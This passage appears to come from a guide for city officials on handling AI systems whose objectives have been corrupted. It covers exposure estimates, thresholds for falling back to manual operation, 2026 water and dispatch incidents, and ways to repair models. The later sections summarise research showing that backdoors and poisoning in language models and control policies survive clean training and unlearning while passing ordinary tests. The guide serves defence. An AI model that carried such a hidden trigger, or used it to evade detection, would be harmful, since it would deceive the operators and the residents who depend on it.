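Responding to an attack can also cause harm. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes an older study in which the death rate among heart attack patients was higher for months and years after a hospital data breach. The study attributed this to the hospitals' new security measures, not to the hackers. Breached hospitals may differ from others in ways the study could not control for, but the explanation is plausible because an extra login step adds time for every patient. A city that adds approval steps to its dispatch software after an attack should measure how many seconds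 they add to each call.

### Giving a range when the start date is unknown

An investigator often knows when a corrupted rule stopped applying but not when it started. It started no later than the earliest record that shows it. If it stayed in place continuously, it started no earlier than the last check that reliably showed the approved rule.

Suppose the last reliable match came 21 days before the city removed the one-minute change, and the oldest altered backup dates from 10 days before the removal. The exposure interval is then between 10 and 21 days. At 100 minutes of delay a day, the total delay is between 1,000 and 2,100 minutes.

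The harm per day is uncertain too. The district made about 1,000 calls in those 10 days. With a standard deviation of 4 minutes, their average delay has a margin of error of about a quarter of a minute, so the daily harm is somewhere between 75 and 125 minutes. Multiplying the low figures for daily harm and duration gives 750 minutes, and multiplying the high ones gives 2,625. This range is deliberately cautious, since daily harm and duration are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The city should publish the range with the two dates, so that anyone who finds an older altered record can revise it.

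Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range:

- **Saved scores.** If the system recorded each call's score and inputs, the city can recalculate old scores with the approved rule. The first mismatch may date the change to within minutes.
- **Backups.** An engineer can open the middle backup, see whether it contains the altered rule, and then search only the earlier or later half. Five such checks are enough to find the first altered copy among 30 nightly backups, if the rule changed only once.
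- **Response times.** The city can look for the day on which the district's average shifted. By a standard approximation, this would usually date the one-minute change to within about two days either way, but the quarter-minute change only to within about four weeks. Day-to-day variation would widen both.

If an attacker switches a rule on and off, a check made while it is off can find the approved objective even though the attack has already begun. The city instead has to count the hours when the rule was on and multiply them by the harm per hour for that time of day, when crews may be unusually busy.

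Sometimes no reliable match exists, and the earliest possible start is the day the system went into service, which may be years ago. That date gives only an upper limit, and the city should not average it with the lower end of the range to get a best estimate. The city can defend the lower end because it rests on records that show the altered rule in use.

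## Deciding when to switch to manual or fixed-rule operation

A city that suspects its AI system's objective has been corrupted usually has to decide what to do before it is sure. If it leaves the system running, the harm may continue. If it switches to manual or fixed-rule operation, the service will be slower or need more staff, even if the suspicion proves wrong.

### The switching threshold

The simplest rule is to switch when

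probability of corruption × harm per day > cost of the fallback per day.

The threshold probability of an attack is therefore the daily harm from the fallback divided by the daily harm from the attack. In the dispatch example, the one-minute change adds 100 minutes of waiting a day in the affected district. If manual dispatch adds 0.2 minutes to each of the city's 1,000 daily calls, it adds 200 minutes a day, twice the waiting it would prevent. On this measure, switching the whole city to manual dispatch would not be worthwhile even if the city were certain of the attack.

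Handling only the district's 100 calls by hand takes 20 minutes a day, which is worthwhile if the probability of corruption is above 20 percent. A dispatcher would calculate each call's score from the approved formula and override the software. Call A would get its 8 back and go ahead of call B. This works only if the city knows which calls the change affects. If the attacker raised the weight on waiting instead, every score in the city would be wrong.

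#### From an alarm to a probability

The probability that an alarm signals a corrupted rule depends on how common the city thinks corrupted rules are. The error rates used earlier for response-time tests were one false alarm in 1,000 tests and a 90 percent chance of catching a real delay. If the city thinks that one test in 10,000 coincides with a corrupted rule, then 10 million tests would produce 900 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A single alarm would then mean about an 8 percent chance of a corrupted rule, too low to justify even the one-district fallback. If the city thinks the figure is one test in 1,000, the same alarm means a 47 percent chance, and the city should switch.

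Nobody has good data for choosing between those two starting figures, because there is no publicly confirmed attack on a learned objective in any city. Gathering more evidence is usually better than arguing about the starting figure. Replaying the day's calls through the approved version would show within minutes whether the live rule differs. If it does, one phone call may be enough to find out whether somebody approved the difference.

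If the one-minute change is real, taking an hour for that check adds about 4 minutes of waiting, so the city can normally take the time in dispatch. It has less room to do so with the water tank that overflows after five hours, because the check would use a fifth of the time available.

#### The cost of changing over

Switching also causes a one-off delay, as staff move to other desks and calls wait during the handover. Suppose changing over and back adds 40 minutes of waiting in total. If the city expects to need the one-district fallback for two days, it would add 2 × 20 + 40 = 80 minutes of waiting to avoid 200, and the threshold rises from 20 percent to 40. For ten days, the threshold is 24 percent. A city that can restore the approved rule within hours may reasonably skip the fallback.

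### What the count of minutes leaves out

The figures above treat every minute as equal, and the conclusion about citywide manual dispatch depends heavily on that.

The severity of the delays matters most. The one-minute change makes half of the district's callers wait two extra minutes, while manual dispatch makes everyone wait 12 extra seconds. If harm grows with the square of the added delay, the daily harm is 50 × 2² = 200 from the corrupted rule and 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 from citywide manual dispatch. Citywide manual dispatch, which was never worthwhile before, then becomes worthwhile when the probability of corruption exceeds 20 percent. The threshold for switching only the one district falls to 2 percent.

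But that assumes manual dispatch delays every call by the same 12 seconds. If it delays one call in ten by two minutes and the rest not at all, the average is still 12 seconds, but the score is 100 × 2² = 400 and the fallback is again never worth it. The second pattern seems more likely on a busy night, when calls arrive faster than people can sort them. To find out which pattern applies, a city has to time its own dispatchers in a drill, because the average delay is the same in both.

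Fairness is harder to put into a formula. If the city subtracted the minutes that other callers gain, it might find that no fallback passes the test at any probability. Most people would object to that result, because somebody has deliberately put one neighbourhood at the back of the queue. The council could, for example, count each minute lost to discrimination as three minutes, which would lower the threshold for citywide manual dispatch to 67 percent. Choosing that weight is a political decision, so elected officials should make it before an incident.

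The attacker may also still have access and widen the change. If there is a 5 percent chance each day of a wider change that adds 3,000 minutes of harm, the expected harm rises from 100 minutes a day to 250, and the threshold for citywide manual dispatch falls from 200 percent to 80 percent. Handling only one district by hand would not protect against a wider change.

These omissions mostly favour switching earlier, but the risk of deliberate false alarms favours waiting, because an attacker who can make the city distrust a healthy system can force it into manual operation. In the example, false alarms that pushed the whole city into manual dispatch would lose 200 minutes a day, twice as much as the corrupted rule.

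### The options

| Option | What it stops | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Everything the system decides | The whole service, unless a reserve or a neighbour can supply it | Dispatch, which cannot pause |
| Isolation from outside networks | An outsider who wants to widen or adjust the change | Remote monitoring, vendors' help and outside data | A changed rule that is already inside keeps running |
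| One district by hand | Harm to a group the city has identified | 20 minutes of waiting a day in the example | Changes that are wider than the city thinks |
| Fixed signal plans | Bad choices by a learned controller, and false vehicle counts | Longer journeys in ordinary traffic | An attacker who can edit the plans |
| Human approval of each action | Actions that look wrong to a person | A few seconds or more for each action | Actions that look reasonable, or come too fast to check |

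Full shutdown can do little harm where the service has a reserve. A water tower keeps supplying homes for a limited time after the pumps stop. According to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI has warned that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

Human approval offers little protection against a subtle change to the scoring formula. A dispatcher who sees call B at 7.5 and call A at 7 will approve sending the crew to B, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. To catch the change, the dispatcher needs to see the approved formula's score beside the live one. Even then, it makes sense to ask for approval only when the two formulas disagree about which call should go first, so that staff don't have to click through a thousand correct recommendations a day. For a traffic controller that chooses a phase every ten seconds,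 staff would have to approve 8,640 decisions a day at each intersection, which is more than they could handle.

A clean copy of the approved formula on a separate computer would cost less than any option in the table. The city can rely on such a copy only after ruling out a bad baseline, which is part of restoring the system.

The city can also combine several options, each with its own threshold. Suppose that cutting off the vendor's connection and the outside feeds causes 15 minutes of harm a day, because roadworks corrections no longer arrive, but would prevent all 150 minutes of expected harm from a wider change. Cutting them off is then worthwhile when the probability of such a change is above 10 percent. The city could cut the outside links at 10 percent and switch the district to manual operation at 20 percent. Cutting the links achieves much less if the attacker is an employee inside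 the building.

### Isolating vital systems

Official guidance on isolation takes the same gradual approach. On 28 July 2026, CISA (2026) announced *CI Fortify* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which it wrote with Australia's cyber security centre, the FBI and international partners. The guidance is for critical infrastructure operators who need to cut their control systems off from every other network and keep the service running.

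The agencies set out six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver the service.
2. Identify the customers who depend on it most, such as hospitals, and set a target for what they need, for example in gallons a day.
3. Group equipment by how critical it is and how exposed it is to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including vendors' emergency access.
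5. Build points where staff can physically separate the vital systems from the rest.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The fifth step will probably be the most expensive, because a physically separate control network needs its own switches, routers and computers. The control network may also depend on the office network in ways that nobody notices until the link is gone, such as for logins, backups or the correct time. If a pump controller needs an office server to confirm an operator's password, cutting the link during an attack would lock the operator out.

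The agencies illustrate the plan with a fictional electricity company that isolates itself in five stages. It first disables access for people working from home, then remote access from inside its own buildings. Next it cuts all links between the control network and other networks, and then the less important links to other companies' control systems. Finally it isolates the vital systems completely. The company sets the trigger for each stage in advance. The agencies accept a graduated plan only if its last stage is total isolation.

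They recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems periodically, because a test of one system may miss something that two of them share. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan. After isolation, staff should keep checking that nobody has reconnected the networks by accident.

Isolated systems fall behind on security updates, outsiders can see less of what is happening, and staff carry files in on removable drives, which is probably how Stuxnet reached Natanz. Isolation also creates manual work, so an operator has to plan for staffing as well as for the disconnection itself, possibly for a long period when other utilities are competing for the same contractors, fuel and chemicals.

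The guidance deals with keeping attackers out and containing them, so it helps only partly with a corrupted objective. A pump with the wrong setpoint will keep holding it after isolation. A dispatch centre also can't be isolated completely, because it has to receive calls and talk to ambulances. For services like this, the agencies advise strengthening the boundary and preparing to rebuild the vital systems quickly.

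### Fallback in practice in 2026

#### Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. According to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*, the state counted any system where investigators found malicious activity, even if no one lost water. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports attacks on nine more systems in Michigan and says most of the affected utilities kept running under manual control.

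Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, had the most serious trouble of the four Minnesota cities that publicly described their experience. The attackers shut down the operating controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant, according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). Staff noticed the problem with the well before any automatic alert reached them. They isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*.

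Braham's water tower normally holds about two days' supply, so a 90-minute stoppage would use roughly 3 percent of it. Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that the city still asked residents to save water for a few hours. That was sensible, because nobody knew yet how long the repair would take.

The other three cities kept their services running:

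- **Plymouth**, with about 80,000 people, lost cellular communication with two water towers and several wastewater lift stations. Crews ran them by hand until the connection returned on the Tuesday afternoon.
- **South St. Paul** found the problem early on Monday and moved its public works staff to manual operation at once.
- **Maple Plain** did the same for the controls it lost. It also declared a local state of emergency to support its response, according to The Hacker News (2026).

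Braham's fallback to manual operation lasted far longer than the outage. The mayor told The Bond Buyer that the city had taken the plant off the internet and would run it manually for the foreseeable future. This takes more staff time on site, and he did not yet know what it would cost. A city that estimates the cost of a fallback from the first day's disruption may leave out most of that cost.

#### Suisun City's dispatchers

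Malicious software infected the systems of Suisun City, California, at about 5:45 a.m. on 7 August 2026. The city shut down its entire network to contain the attack and preserve evidence. Its dispatchers moved to the Solano County sheriff's centre, so residents who called 911 still reached a Suisun City dispatcher, as KTVU's *Suisun City cyberattack forces closure of City Hall, 911 re-routing* reports.

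The arrangement was still in place on 22 September, 46 days later, according to Suisun City's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026). The public could not access all City Hall departments again until that week. The water payment counter reopened on 18 August but took only cash and cheques, and the city twice postponed cutting off customers who had not paid. Permit applications and public records requests continued online throughout, because the city ran them on systems outside its own network.

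Police and firefighters kept responding to calls, but the city's log doesn't include response times. Without them, we can't tell how much this fallback slowed responses, if at all, and we need that figure to apply the switching rule.

#### When the fallback fails too

An outage in Oakland, California, in October 2026 gives slightly more detail, although cut cables caused it, not a cyberattack. The police dispatch system froze at 8:30 p.m., and both of the department's fallback systems failed, according to KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption*. The department began transferring calls to the county sheriff and the fire department's dispatchers at 9:45 p.m., 75 minutes after the freeze. In the hypothetical city with 1,000 calls a day, about 52 calls would have come in during that time.

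A sheriff's sergeant said that nobody had reported delays. But Oakland's dispatchers could handle only the most urgent category of call, so other callers may have faced delays or given up. A city that judges a fallback by its response times should also count the calls that the fallback can't handle. Phone service was back on Friday morning, about 36 hours after the failure, according to CBS News' *Oakland 911 system restored, investigation underway after police find cut cables*. Bucks County, Pennsylvania, relied on a fallback for longer after a 2024 ransomware attack disabled its computer-aided dispatch for nine days, according to WHYY's *Bucks County’s 911 dispatch system up and running after 9-day outage*.

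#### What these cases leave open

All of these cities switched after a disruption they could see. Once a pump has stopped or a screen has frozen, it is virtually certain that something is wrong, and the city only has to choose which fallback to use. None of the cases shows a city deciding to distrust a system that seemed to be working.

None of them proves that an attacker changed an objective, either. The FBI (2026) reported that the July intruders locked operators out by changing addresses and passwords. The one partial exception is a report by LevelBlue, a security company, that at least one affected organisation found altered project files after noticing differences in control logic across several sites. LevelBlue does not say what the altered logic did.

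### Who decides at night

Attacks and equipment failures can happen outside office hours. Suisun City's infection came before dawn, and in Clayton County, Georgia, a pump station failed overnight during the July attacks and led to a brief boil-water notice, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). If the only person who may switch to manual operation is a department head who arrives at 8 a.m., an attack found at midnight continues for eight more hours. In that time, the one-minute change would add about 33 minutes of waiting, or more on a busy night.

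In Minnesota, local water operators are responsible for deciding whether to take equipment offline. A city could similarly give the shift supervisor written authority to take the less disruptive and more easily reversed steps, such as cutting the vendor's connection or running one district manually. Shutting down the whole service could still require calling a senior official, or a named deputy if the official doesn't answer.

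The written rule should give triggers that a tired shift supervisor can check at 3 a.m., such as "Switch the district to manual operation if the replay disagrees with the live scores on five calls and no approved change is on record." A trigger like "Switch if the probability exceeds 20 percent" is no use to a supervisor during a shift. The city can do the arithmetic beforehand and choose a checkable trigger that roughly matches the probability threshold.

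The rules on who can start or cancel the fallback also have to account for insiders. An engineer who had corrupted the rule would have a strong reason to call the alarm false. One safeguard is to let any supervisor start the fallback alone but require two people to cancel it, at least one of whom cannot edit the rule. Supervisors also need to know that they won't be punished for a false alarm made in good faith, or they will wait until they are certain and act too late.

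#### Why staff must practise

Practicing manual dispatch lowers the threshold for switching to it, as well as the risk of mistakes. If dispatchers who have never worked by hand add 0.5 minutes to each call, the one-district fallback adds 50 minutes a day and is worth it only if the probability of an attack is above 50 percent. If regular drills cut the delay to 0.1 minutes per call, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and the city can act on much weaker evidence.

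Drills also show whether the city has enough people. McLaughlin interviewed one of the two operators who run the water and wastewater systems in Cavendish, Vermont. If a manual fallback needed somebody on site around the clock, each operator would have to work 84 hours a week. They could keep that up for a weekend, but not for the month and a half that Suisun City's dispatchers spent in their borrowed centre.

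Chris Butera, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, likewise urged operators to plan and practise running essential services by manual or alternative control routes, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities*. A useful drill would include a busy evening and use the paper copy of the plan. It should also switch off everything the attacker might control, since manual dispatch offers little protection if dispatchers are reading altered records from the same database.

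### Rebuilding false sensor data

If the objective is intact and only the sensor data are false, the city may not need to abandon automatic control. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between the sensors and a traffic signal controller and replaces suspect readings with an estimate of the real traffic, without changing the controller.

MDRC is a *diffusion model*, the kind of AI behind many image generators. In training, the software adds random noise to genuine traffic records and learns to predict what it added. In use, it works in three steps:

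1. A separate detector reports that the current readings are suspect.
2. MDRC treats the errors in them as noise and removes it in stages, guided by the preceding traffic states and the last signal phase. If some sensors have failed completely, it keeps the good readings and fills in values that fit them.
3. The controller receives the rebuilt readings and chooses a phase as usual.

The researchers trained the model on several cities at once so that a new city could adapt it with only a small amount of its own data.

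Li and colleagues compared MDRC with RobustLight, an earlier defence, in simulations based on traffic in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Average travel time was 6.77 percent lower with MDRC when the data were false and 12.75 percent lower when sensors were missing. MDRC did not do better in every comparison. For example, when the researchers moved the model to New York with some sensors missing, it did worse than RobustLight in one of the two sets of traffic.

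The same results show when a fixed timetable is the better choice. In one set of Jinan traffic, the average journey took 428 seconds under fixed timing. Under one learned controller with no defence, it took 317 seconds during a mild attack and 497 during a heavy one. If the mild case stands in for normal operation, switching to the timetable adds 111 seconds to the average journey in normal operation and saves 69 under heavy attack. Without the MDRC defence, the city should therefore switch when the probability of a heavy attack is above about 62 percent. With MDRC, the average journey took 330 seconds under the heavy attack, so the city would do better to keep the controller running.

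But when half the sensors are missing, a fixed timetable sometimes works better. In the paper's tests of three controllers on five Chinese traffic datasets, the timetable beat the controller with MDRC in 6 of 15 cases. One controller in Jinan averaged 867 seconds with MDRC, about twice the timetable's 428. A city that loses half its sensors should probably compare both options in a simulation of its own streets before relying on the rebuilt data.

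Li and colleagues also tested parts of the system on real equipment. They took an hour of readings from twelve roadside detector channels, hid half of them, and found that MDRC recovered much of the missing pattern. They then connected roadside radars, a server and a commercial signal controller for 9.16 hours. The system produced a usable decision in 99.79 percent of 32,389 cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. They measured MDRC's computing time separately and estimate that the whole process would take about 38 milliseconds of each one-second cycle. This suggests that MDRC is fast enough for a real intersection, but does not show that using it would reduce delays there.

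The researchers also tested MDRC without the detector, applying it directly to data they knew to be bad, so the results do not show what happens when the detector misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

MDRC cannot help when the controller's objective has changed, and Li and colleagues exclude attacks on the controller's logic, parameters, rewards and training data. More accurate traffic readings do not correct a corrupted objective. If a backdoor is triggered by how the attacker's car actually moves, an accurate reconstruction will preserve the trigger.

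The city therefore needs the result of a replay before it chooses a remedy. If the approved version and the live controller produce different outputs, the city needs a fallback that does not use the live objective. If the outputs are the same but the readings do not match the queues on the street, rebuilding the data may be enough.

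## Removing the change and returning to service

Once a fallback is running, or a clean copy of the formula is ranking the calls, the city has time to remove the corrupted objective properly. Staff will want to put the approved rule back at once, but that should usually be the fourth step:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Close the attacker's access.
3. Find every copy of the change.
4. Restore the approved version.
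5. Test it.
6. Return it to service in stages.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) supports this order, though it covers cyberattacks in general rather than AI. It recommends fixing the root causes of an incident and checking the restored systems before anyone relies on them again.

### What happens when restoration comes first

Suppose an intruder steals a database administrator's password and uses it to subtract a point from one district's calls. At noon on Monday, an engineer notices and reinstalls the approved settings. At 6 p.m., the intruder sees this and puts the change back.

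The repair lasted six hours and saved the district about 25 minutes of waiting. But it also alerted the intruder and overwrote the altered file, which might have shown when the change was made and from which account. The intruder can now try something subtler, such as a 15-second delay, which could do more harm in total because it would take weeks to show up in response times. Maroochy Shire's contractor had a similar experience when it reinstalled the pumping stations' software while Boden still had a working radio.

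Staff should collect evidence before they cut off the attacker's access, because some of it is easily lost. Restarting a computer erases the settings in its memory, so staff should copy those first, then the files, the logs and the program inside each PLC. For a learned system, they should also copy the model's files, its training data and any prompts. They should record a hash of each copy and who has handled it. Taking an hour to copy evidence does little harm in dispatch, but if a tank is about to overflow, the operator should take manual control at once and accept losing some evidence.

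The city should then close every route on its list of people and devices that can change the rule, preferably on the same evening. If it changes the stolen password on Monday but leaves the vendor's modem connected until Thursday, the intruder has three days to create another way in. Staff also need to end open sessions and replace any signing keys the intruder could have copied. Los Angeles tried to lock its engineers out in 2006 and failed, so the city should test each old route afterwards. If the suspect may be an employee, nobody on the list should issue the new passwords.

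Some organisations deliberately leave an attacker active in a monitored environment to learn more. NIST advises discussing this with lawyers first and warns that the attacker could use the delay to break into other systems. A city could reduce the harm by leaving the corrupted dispatch program running but disconnecting it from the crews. This would protect callers from the altered rule, but the intruder could still attack the rest of the network.

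### Finding every copy

Suppose the dispatch centre has a standby server that copies the main server's settings every night. The city repairs the main server but forgets the standby. Three weeks later, a power fault moves dispatch to the standby, which still subtracts the point.

Other copies could be on an engineer's laptop, in the template for the next software release, or in other PLCs that use the same reusable module. Searching for the altered file's hash would miss a copy with even one extra blank line. It is safer to test every copy that can score a call with the two test calls that differ only in district.

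The FBI advisory on the 2026 PLC attacks recommends checking the logs and settings of all connected devices, including modems, operators' screens and workstations. If the attackers seem to have reached a device, its owner should *reimage* it (wipe it and reinstall its software from a clean copy). NIST adds that an organisation may have to replace the hardware after an attack by a very skilled intruder whose methods remain partly unknown.

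### Restoring rules and control logic

A written rule is the easiest thing to restore. Staff install the signed settings from the offline baseline, restart the program to clear the old values from memory, and compare every value in use with the baseline.

Control logic needs more care. The FBI advisory warns owners to check that a backup contains no malicious logic before they load it. A routine backup copies whatever program the controller holds, so one made during the attack will restore the attacker's program without any error message. For a pump's PLC, the work could go like this:

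1. An operator runs the pump by hand.
2. An engineer saves the altered program as evidence.
3. On a clean computer, the engineer compares the backup with known-good logic, including the reusable modules and the input and output settings.
4. The engineer turns the controller's switch out of "run", loads the program and turns the switch straight back.
5. The engineer reads the program back from the controller, compares it with the approved one and restores the setpoints separately.

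An old program can also be wrong because the equipment has changed since it was saved. If the utility replaced a level sensor in August, a program saved in June may misread the new sensor's signal. The engineer therefore has to reapply the approved changes made since the backup, taking them from the change record rather than the altered program.

### Choosing a restore point

A city often doesn't know when an attack began. Suppose it backs up the whole dispatch server every Sunday and discovers the altered rule on Thursday 26 November.

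| Backup | Scoring rule | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Approved | No sign of an intruder |
| 8 November | Approved | An unexplained administrator login on 3 November |
| 15 November | Altered | The same login |
| 22 November | Altered | The same login |

The 8 November backup is the latest with the approved rule, but it is a poor choice because the intruder may have logged in on 3 November and created a hidden account, which restoring that backup would bring back. The 1 November backup is safer, although the intruder may have logged in before the first login that the city can find.

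Restoring everything from 1 November would lose 25 days of records, or about 25,000 calls. The city can instead take the rule from the signed baseline, the dispatch program from the supplier's original installer, and the call records from the newest copy, without that copy's programs or accounts. NIST similarly recommends considering whether to restore all files or only the affected ones.

If the city keeps only four weekly backups, the one made on Sunday, three days after the discovery, will overwrite the backup from 1 November. So staff should stop the automatic deletion of old backups as soon as they suspect an attack.

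Finding an approved rule in a backup doesn't prove that the backup was made before the attack, since the attacker may have been switching the change on and off. If the logs don't go back far enough to show which came first, the city should rebuild the programs from their original installers.

### Repairing a learned model

An engineer can delete the term that subtracts a point, but a trained model has no equivalent line of code. The main options for repairing the model differ in cost and in how far the city can trust the result.

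| Method | Time and cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | Usually quick, if the city kept one; loses later improvements | Good only if that model predates the attack |
| Retrain from scratch on cleaned data | The full cost of training | The best available, if the city finds all the false data |
| Fine-tune (train a little further) on clean data | A fraction of full training | Weak, because a backdoor can survive |
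| Prune (remove the parts linked to the backdoor) | Fairly cheap; may reduce normal performance | Depends on finding the right parts |
| Machine unlearning (adjust the model to cancel the effect of chosen data) | Cheaper than retraining | Varies greatly with the attack and the method |

Retraining is probably the easy choice for a small traffic-signal controller. Saleh and colleagues trained five copies of theirs for one study, so a city can reasonably expect its supplier to retrain one. The cheaper methods matter most for large language models, because full retraining may be unaffordable and only the vendor can do it.

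Returning to an earlier model works well when the city knows it approved that model before the attack. It doesn't help if the supplier's original model was already poisoned, because every later version came from it.

#### Why further clean training may not help

The Sleeper Agents study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), the best-known early warning of this problem, showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a language model's backdoor (recounted in Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026).

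In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that backdoors can survive clean training. They planted backdoors in language models during the first stage of training, then put the models through three further stages of clean training. With the more successful type of trigger, the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, produced the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0 percent of test requests after the first clean stage, 91.3 percent after the second and 92.7 percent after the third.

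A backdoor with a different type of trigger worked for only 10.5 percent of requests at the end, and the attack succeeded less often in smaller models. But ordinary tests would not have revealed either backdoor. On one set of general tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations for why the effects of poisoned data persist. Poisoned examples seem to move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more training. They also seem to move the parameters in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so training on clean data does little to reverse the change. The evidence for both explanations comes from much simpler models than the ones on which the unlearning methods failed,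 so they remain hypotheses.

#### Retraining when some poison remains

Retraining from scratch removes the effect of false data only if the city first removes the data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1 percent of the images used to train a classifier, then retrained it without the manipulated images they assumed a developer had found. Removing even 80 percent of the manipulated images was not enough to eliminate the harmful effect.

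This result is a problem for a city that has cleaned its records and assumes that retraining will complete the repair. If an attacker falsified 20 inspection results and the city corrects 16, the other four could still affect the retrained system. The threshold will be different for inspection records, but the city should look for more false records before paying to retrain.

One method in the same study, selective synaptic dampening, did better with incomplete information. It weakens the parameters that matter much more to the bad examples than to the rest. It removed a backdoor after the researchers identified only 10 percent of the poisoned images, but lowered the model's general accuracy. It failed completely against an attack that swapped labels between two classes. An improved version in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 percent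 to 1.41 percent.

Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, corrected the effect of manipulated data on graph neural networks with only 5 percent of that data identified. These networks work on data about connected things, such as roads that join intersections. The method did better than retraining without the identified data and was eight times as efficient. A city that uses graph neural networks could try it, but shouldn't expect the same result with a language model.

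#### What unlearning leaves behind

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10 percent of the computing used in the original training. No method removed every kind of poison they tested. When the poison had lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6 percent, further training on the clean data raised it to 86.7 percent, close to the 89.2 percent that retraining achieved. But the same method typically failed against poison aimed at particular images. Two other methods left the classifier guessing at random.

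A common test of unlearning was also misleading. It checks whether the model still responds to the deleted examples as it does to data it was trained on. Most of the methods did well on this test, but a more sensitive one found traces of the deleted data in every case. *MUBox* (2025), another comparison of unlearning methods, also found that success at removing poison varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack.

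Unlearning can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose a hidden phrase makes the complaint sorter label an urgent complaint "reject". A popular method, *gradient ascent*, trains the model to avoid "reject" whenever the phrase appears. The model may then label the complaint "routine". The original attack no longer works, but the phrase still keeps the complaint from being marked urgent.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. Their method also keeps the model's internal calculations similar in both cases and limits how far its parameters can move, to protect normal performance. In tests on text classifiers, it reduced the shifts caused by the trigger, but it needs the trigger or a good guess at it. They say the method is not guaranteed to work on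 triggers outside the set used in training.

A vendor that removes one known backdoor may, by luck, also remove others that nobody has found. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in language models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that changed the output to German also suppressed one that changed it to French. But removing backdoors of other kinds hardly affected two that made the model print a fixed sentence. Further training without any triggers left all the backdoors working. The city therefore still has to test for other backdoors after the vendor removes a known one.

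#### Policies that control equipment

Backdoors in reinforcement-learning policies are harder to find because a trigger may be a series of events, such as the speed changes of the car ahead. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for such triggers in a simulator. It tries different sequences of another agent's actions and spends more time on those that lower the policy's reward. It doesn't need access to the policy's parameters.

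In a simulated mobile phone network, the search found a trigger in 94 percent of trials when the backdoor responded easily and in 74 percent when it rarely responded. An earlier method found one in 12 percent of trials in the harder case. The search reported no triggers in policies without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search cannot cover every possible sequence, so it may miss a rare trigger.

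A backdoor that gives one car a green light may barely change the total waiting time at a traffic signal, so a search guided by that total could miss it. The longest wait on any approach, or the wait of a single test car, would be a better score.

Once the search has found a trigger, *Plan2Cleanse* monitors for it and, when it appears, replaces the policy's action with one that does better in a short simulation. The policy itself doesn't change. Results from the video game Breakout suggest this could be useful while the city waits for a new model.

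| Defence | Score without the trigger | Score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 16.3 |
| BIRD, which removes neurons linked to the backdoor | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the policy | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Provable Defense, which filters what the policy observes | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 22.9 | 20.5 |

BIRD removed the trigger's effect but reduced normal performance by 13 percent. Neural Cleanse did more damage than the backdoor. Plan2Cleanse acts only when it recognises a trigger, so it left normal play unchanged but offers no protection against a trigger it never found. It also did less well than a fine-tuning method in one of two simulated robot contests.

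*TMT* (2026) proposes a permanent repair for robot policies. It trains a copy of the policy to take the original's normal actions whether or not the backdoor's trigger is present. The copy would also learn any faults in the original's normal behaviour, so the method suits a backdoor that is active only when triggered, but not a signal controller whose everyday policy came from poisoned rewards.

### Logs written under the corrupted rule

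Removing the rule doesn't remove its effect from the city's records. Suppose the city trains a new dispatch model to imitate decisions from the last 60 days, and the corrupted rule was in force for 51 of those days. If the model learns the average treatment of each district, it will subtract 51 ÷ 60 = 0.85 points from the affected one. A call from that district would have to wait 1.7 minutes longer to rank equally with a call from elsewhere, although nobody has attacked the new model. With a full year of records, the penalty would be 0.14 points, or about 17 seconds.

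The city should keep the time, place and reported severity of each call, which are still accurate unless the attacker falsified them. It should replace the scores with ones recalculated under the approved rule. It should leave the response times out of training, because the attacker's rule also changed where the crews were, and the city cannot recover the response times callers would otherwise have had. Marking records is better than deleting them, since investigators and affected residents may need them later.

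Inspection data is harder to repair because a district that inspectors stopped visiting has no recent records to correct. The city would have to inspect a random sample of places there before retraining the system.

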